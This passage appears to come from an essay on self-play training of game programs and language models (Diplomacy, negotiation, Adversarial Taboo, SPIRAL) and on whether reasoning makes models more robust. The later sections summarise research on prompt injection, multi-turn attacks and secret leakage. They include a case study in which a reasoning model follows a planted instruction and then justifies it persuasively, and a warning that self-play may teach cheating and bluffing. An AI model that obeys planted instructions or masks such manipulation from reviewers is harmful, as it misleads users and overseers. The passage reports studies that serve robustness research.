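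The 2022 study tried to keep self-play close to human conventions. Its program, Diplodocus, first learned to imitate human moves. During self-play, it lost reward for departing from that imitation, much as developers penalise a language model for departing from its starting point. After enough rounds of calculation, the formula given earlier for language models also applies to Diplodocus, with a move's probability in the human imitation as the old probability, the move's expected score as the reward, and λ in place of β. A higher λ keeps the program closer to human play.

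Suppose one move has an expected score one percentage point higher than another. With λ at 0.1, the formula raises its relative weight by about 11%. With λ at 0.0001, the better move gets almost all the weight. Diplodocus modelled the players as a mixture of types with different values of λ, but usually chose its own moves with λ at 0.0001. In effect, it chose strong moves against opponents it modelled as fairly human.

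Bakhtin and colleagues tested the programs in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program. Two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA ranked 32nd, with 13%. The margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but the gap between it and DORA was large.

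Another program, DNVI, began self-play from networks trained on human games, but its moves still became less human as training went on. Against a mixed group of programs, it scored 15%, compared with 13% for DORA and 28% to 29% for Diplodocus. These results weaken the argument that pretraining protects a language model, because self-play can erase what a model learned from people unless something in the training preserves it. A language model's pretraining is far broader than a collection of Diplomacy games, though, so its effects may fade more slowly.

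### Negotiating with a copy

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tested the effect of the goal by training language models on the same game under three scoring rules. Two players divide a collection of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player knows what the items are worth to itself but not to the other. They discuss a split, then each privately submits a list of the items it will take. If the two lists don't add up to the whole collection, both players score 0.

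Let *X* be the value of the first player's items to that player, and *Y* the value of the second player's items to the second. The first player's reward is *X* + λ*Y* and the second's is *Y* + λ*X*, where λ is the weight each player's reward puts on the other player's value. This weight is 1 in the cooperative game, 0 in the mixed game and −1 in the strictly competitive game, which is zero-sum.

In each round, Liao and colleagues had two copies of GPT-3.5 play 500 games, then trained the model on the dialogues with above-average rewards. They ran up to ten rounds and tested the cooperative and mixed versions in more than a thousand games with paid volunteers.

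| Game | With a copy, before training | With a copy, best score | With people, before training | With people, best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Mixed | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |

The highest possible average score in self-play is 15 for the cooperative game and 7.5 for the mixed one. Most of the improvement carried over to games with people, which the theory did not guarantee. But the models had mainly learned to follow the rules and reach a valid agreement, not to bargain well. When a model played the mixed game with a copy of itself, 6.8% of games ended in a valid agreement before training and 96.4% did afterwards. Among mixed games with people that ended in a valid agreement, scores did not rise with further training.

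Self-play produced the worst results under strict competition, although that is the version in which it has a clear target. The models learned to reach agreement with their copies more often but did not improve against GPT-4. In early tests with people, they failed to reach agreement in about 95% of games. They had learned to submit the list of items the *other* player should receive.

Submitting the other player's share by mistake works only with a copy that does the same. Suppose there are three books, two hats and one ball, and the players agree that Alice gets two books and the ball while Bob gets one book and both hats. If both submit the other's share, the lists still add up to the whole collection, so playing against a copy would never expose the mistake. If only Alice does this, both lists contain one book and two hats, and the deal fails.

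This is one of the clearest cases of self-play causing a failure in a language model, but the failure is not an exploitable weakness like KataGo's. In the strictly competitive game, a player can guarantee a score of at least 0 by claiming everything, because the other player either rejects this or gives everything away, so failing to agree is no loss under the scoring rule. The strange habit probably came from the training data. So few games had positive scores that Liao and colleagues also kept games in which the players agreed but scored 0, which meant the model was trained on any habit that led two copies of it to agree.

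Liao and colleagues also looked for drift in the models' language. In earlier work they review, agents trained by self-play invented codes that people couldn't interpret, and even models that started with human language gradually moved away from it. GPT-3.5's language remained understandable. Its dialogues became shorter and its vocabulary shrank in the mixed game, while in the cooperative game its dialogues became longer and its vocabulary did not shrink. In both games, the share of messages that were false or contradictory fell from about a quarter to 6% or less.

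Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to itself. They also suggest that pretraining on text by many people may make self-play resemble practice with varied partners. But there were some signs of overfitting. In the cooperative game, scores with people began to fall before the tenth round. A separate run of the mixed game started from a model trained on GPT-4's games. Between the second and third rounds of that run, the model's score with people fell from 5.8 to 3.6, while its score with a copy of itself fell only from 5.8 to 5.6, so a developer who tracked only the self-play score would have missed most of the decline.

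### Word games and simple board games

Other researchers have used games to improve a language model's general reasoning. In Adversarial Taboo, an attacker knows a secret word and tries to make the defender say it without realising. The defender tries to work out the word and can end the game by announcing a guess, winning if it is right and losing if it is wrong. A program can decide the result by checking for the word, so the game needs no judge.

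*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trained two models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on this game. The models first imitated GPT-4's games, then played copies of themselves for three rounds, using secret words from a list of 50,000. The 7-billion-parameter model's average over eight benchmarks, most of them tests of reasoning, rose from 49.2 to 52.6. A version that imitated GPT-4 and then had additional ordinary training reached 51.2, so self-play accounts for only part of the gain.

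The models also won more often against GPT-4 after each round, but they had begun by copying GPT-4's play, so it was not entirely an outside opponent. Cheng and colleagues warn that models may learn cheating, bluffing and other harmful tricks in such games. They say that they had not studied this sufficiently and that developers should check self-played models thoroughly. Bluffing is fair in a guessing game, but a user would not want an assistant to do it.

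*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used three simpler games: tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker, and a trading negotiation. One model plays both sides and earns a reward only at the end of each game. Some roles are easier to win from than others, so training compares each result with a running average for that game and role. If the first player averages 0.4, a win worth 1 counts as 0.6. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its replies shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

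The training transferred well to other tasks. A 4-billion-parameter model's average on eight tests of maths, science and general knowledge rose from 34.0 to 44.5, although the training included no such problems. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model raised the average only to 39.7. The gains were smaller for models that had already received more training. Llama 3.1's average rose from 23.9 to 25.9, and the average of a model already trained in reasoning rose from 60.4 to 61.8.

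The researchers also tried an opponent from outside the training, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Game against Gemini | Starting model's win rate | Instruction-tuned model's win rate | Win rate after self-play on three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses (in training) | 17.5% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| Simple poker (in training) | 21.5% | 48.5% | 53.9% |
| Negotiation (in training) | 15.6% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
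| Snake | 7.8% | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Pig Dice | 0.2% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| Truth and Deception | 49.6% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

Self-play improved the model at every game, including three it had never practised. The self-play model did worse than the instruction-tuned model only at negotiation, where a player has to deal with a partner's conventions as well as the rules.

Gemini had not trained against the model, so these results don't show how well the model would resist an opponent that had. Results against a single outside opponent can also be misleading. A version of the model trained only on negotiation won 98.6% of its Pig Dice games against Gemini, but 1.1% against versions trained on the other two games.

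A model trained against a fixed opponent, a smaller Gemini model, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play. SPIRAL concludes that the model had learned to exploit patterns in Gemini's play. Similarly, the attacker trained against a fixed defender in the Self-RedTeam study settled on one tactic.

### Search in Go and reasoning in language

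A Go program can look ahead before it moves, and a language model can write out its reasoning before it answers. Both spend more computation on a single decision, but they work differently.

Go's tree search does not work directly on text, partly because there are so many tokens. Even the 10 million visits KataGo used in its longest searches would give each of 100,000 possible next tokens only 100 visits if divided evenly. The search would have to concentrate on tokens to which the model assigns a high probability, and might never reach a good answer that begins with an unlikely one. DORA had a similar limit, because its search covered only moves generated by its network and some variations on them. In one Diplomacy position that its developers describe, France was winning unless Austria played one of exactly two moves, and a random choice would produce one of them about once in a million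 tries.

Text also has less natural units for search than Go does. Every move in Go changes the position, but a single token may be only part of a word, and two different tokens can begin the same argument. There is often no rule for scoring the finished text. A program can work out exactly how a Go board will look after a move, but not how a person will reply to a message.

Search also makes it easier to learn from a game. In *Eric Jang*, an interview with an engineer who rebuilt AlphaGo, Dwarkesh Patel explains that tree search suggests a better choice at every move, which gives the network a specific target. By contrast, basic reinforcement learning for language models has to identify which of more than 100,000 tokens led to the right answer.

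A language model that reasons in words can state a general rule and then follow it. For example, it could write down each liberty of a ring as it counts, to avoid counting any twice. KataGo's search, by contrast, can only look at more positions with the same network, which is probably why it kept losing rings even after very long searches. But a language model that misunderstands the rule may repeat its error throughout its reasoning.

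Most of the evidence suggests that longer reasoning makes models harder to mislead. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave two of OpenAI's early reasoning models more time to reason while under attack. In many cases, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero without any training against those attacks, but there were important exceptions. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) likewise reports that models that skip reasoning to act quickly are vulnerable to false claims in comments on web pages.

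Attackers can also exploit a model's reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that more reasoning helped smaller open models resist prompt injection, but made models less robust when attackers could see the intermediate steps. One reason to expect this is that each extra step is another chance to leak a secret. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of doing so, about 10% of 100-step answers and 63% of 1,000-step answers would contain at least one leak.

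Newer models still have weaknesses of this kind. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine leading reasoning models under pressure over several turns of conversation. Most resisted much better than ordinary models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. A defence that relied on the models' confidence failed because long reasoning had made them overconfident. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (2026), a small case study, describes a reasoning model that followed a planted instruction and then justified the result persuasively, which could make the manipulation harder for a human reviewer to notice.

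For blind spots, it matters most whether reasoning helps on unfamiliar inputs. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data, and its experiments on several models and kinds of attack support this. If the pattern holds generally, reasoning would help least where self-play and pretraining have both left gaps. However, a new attack can still consist of familiar parts, and broad pretraining makes this more likely.

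A language model also has less control over how long it thinks than a Go program does. Researchers who attacked KataGo fixed its number of search visits per move, so the adversary couldn't reduce it. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that a long input cut the average reasoning of one open model, gpt-oss-120b, from 24,180 tokens to 11,876. Telling the model to think as hard as possible lengthened its reasoning by about 14% both with and without the long input, so the long input still cut it by about half. The study did not test attacks, but an attacker who can add text to a model's input might be able to make it think less.
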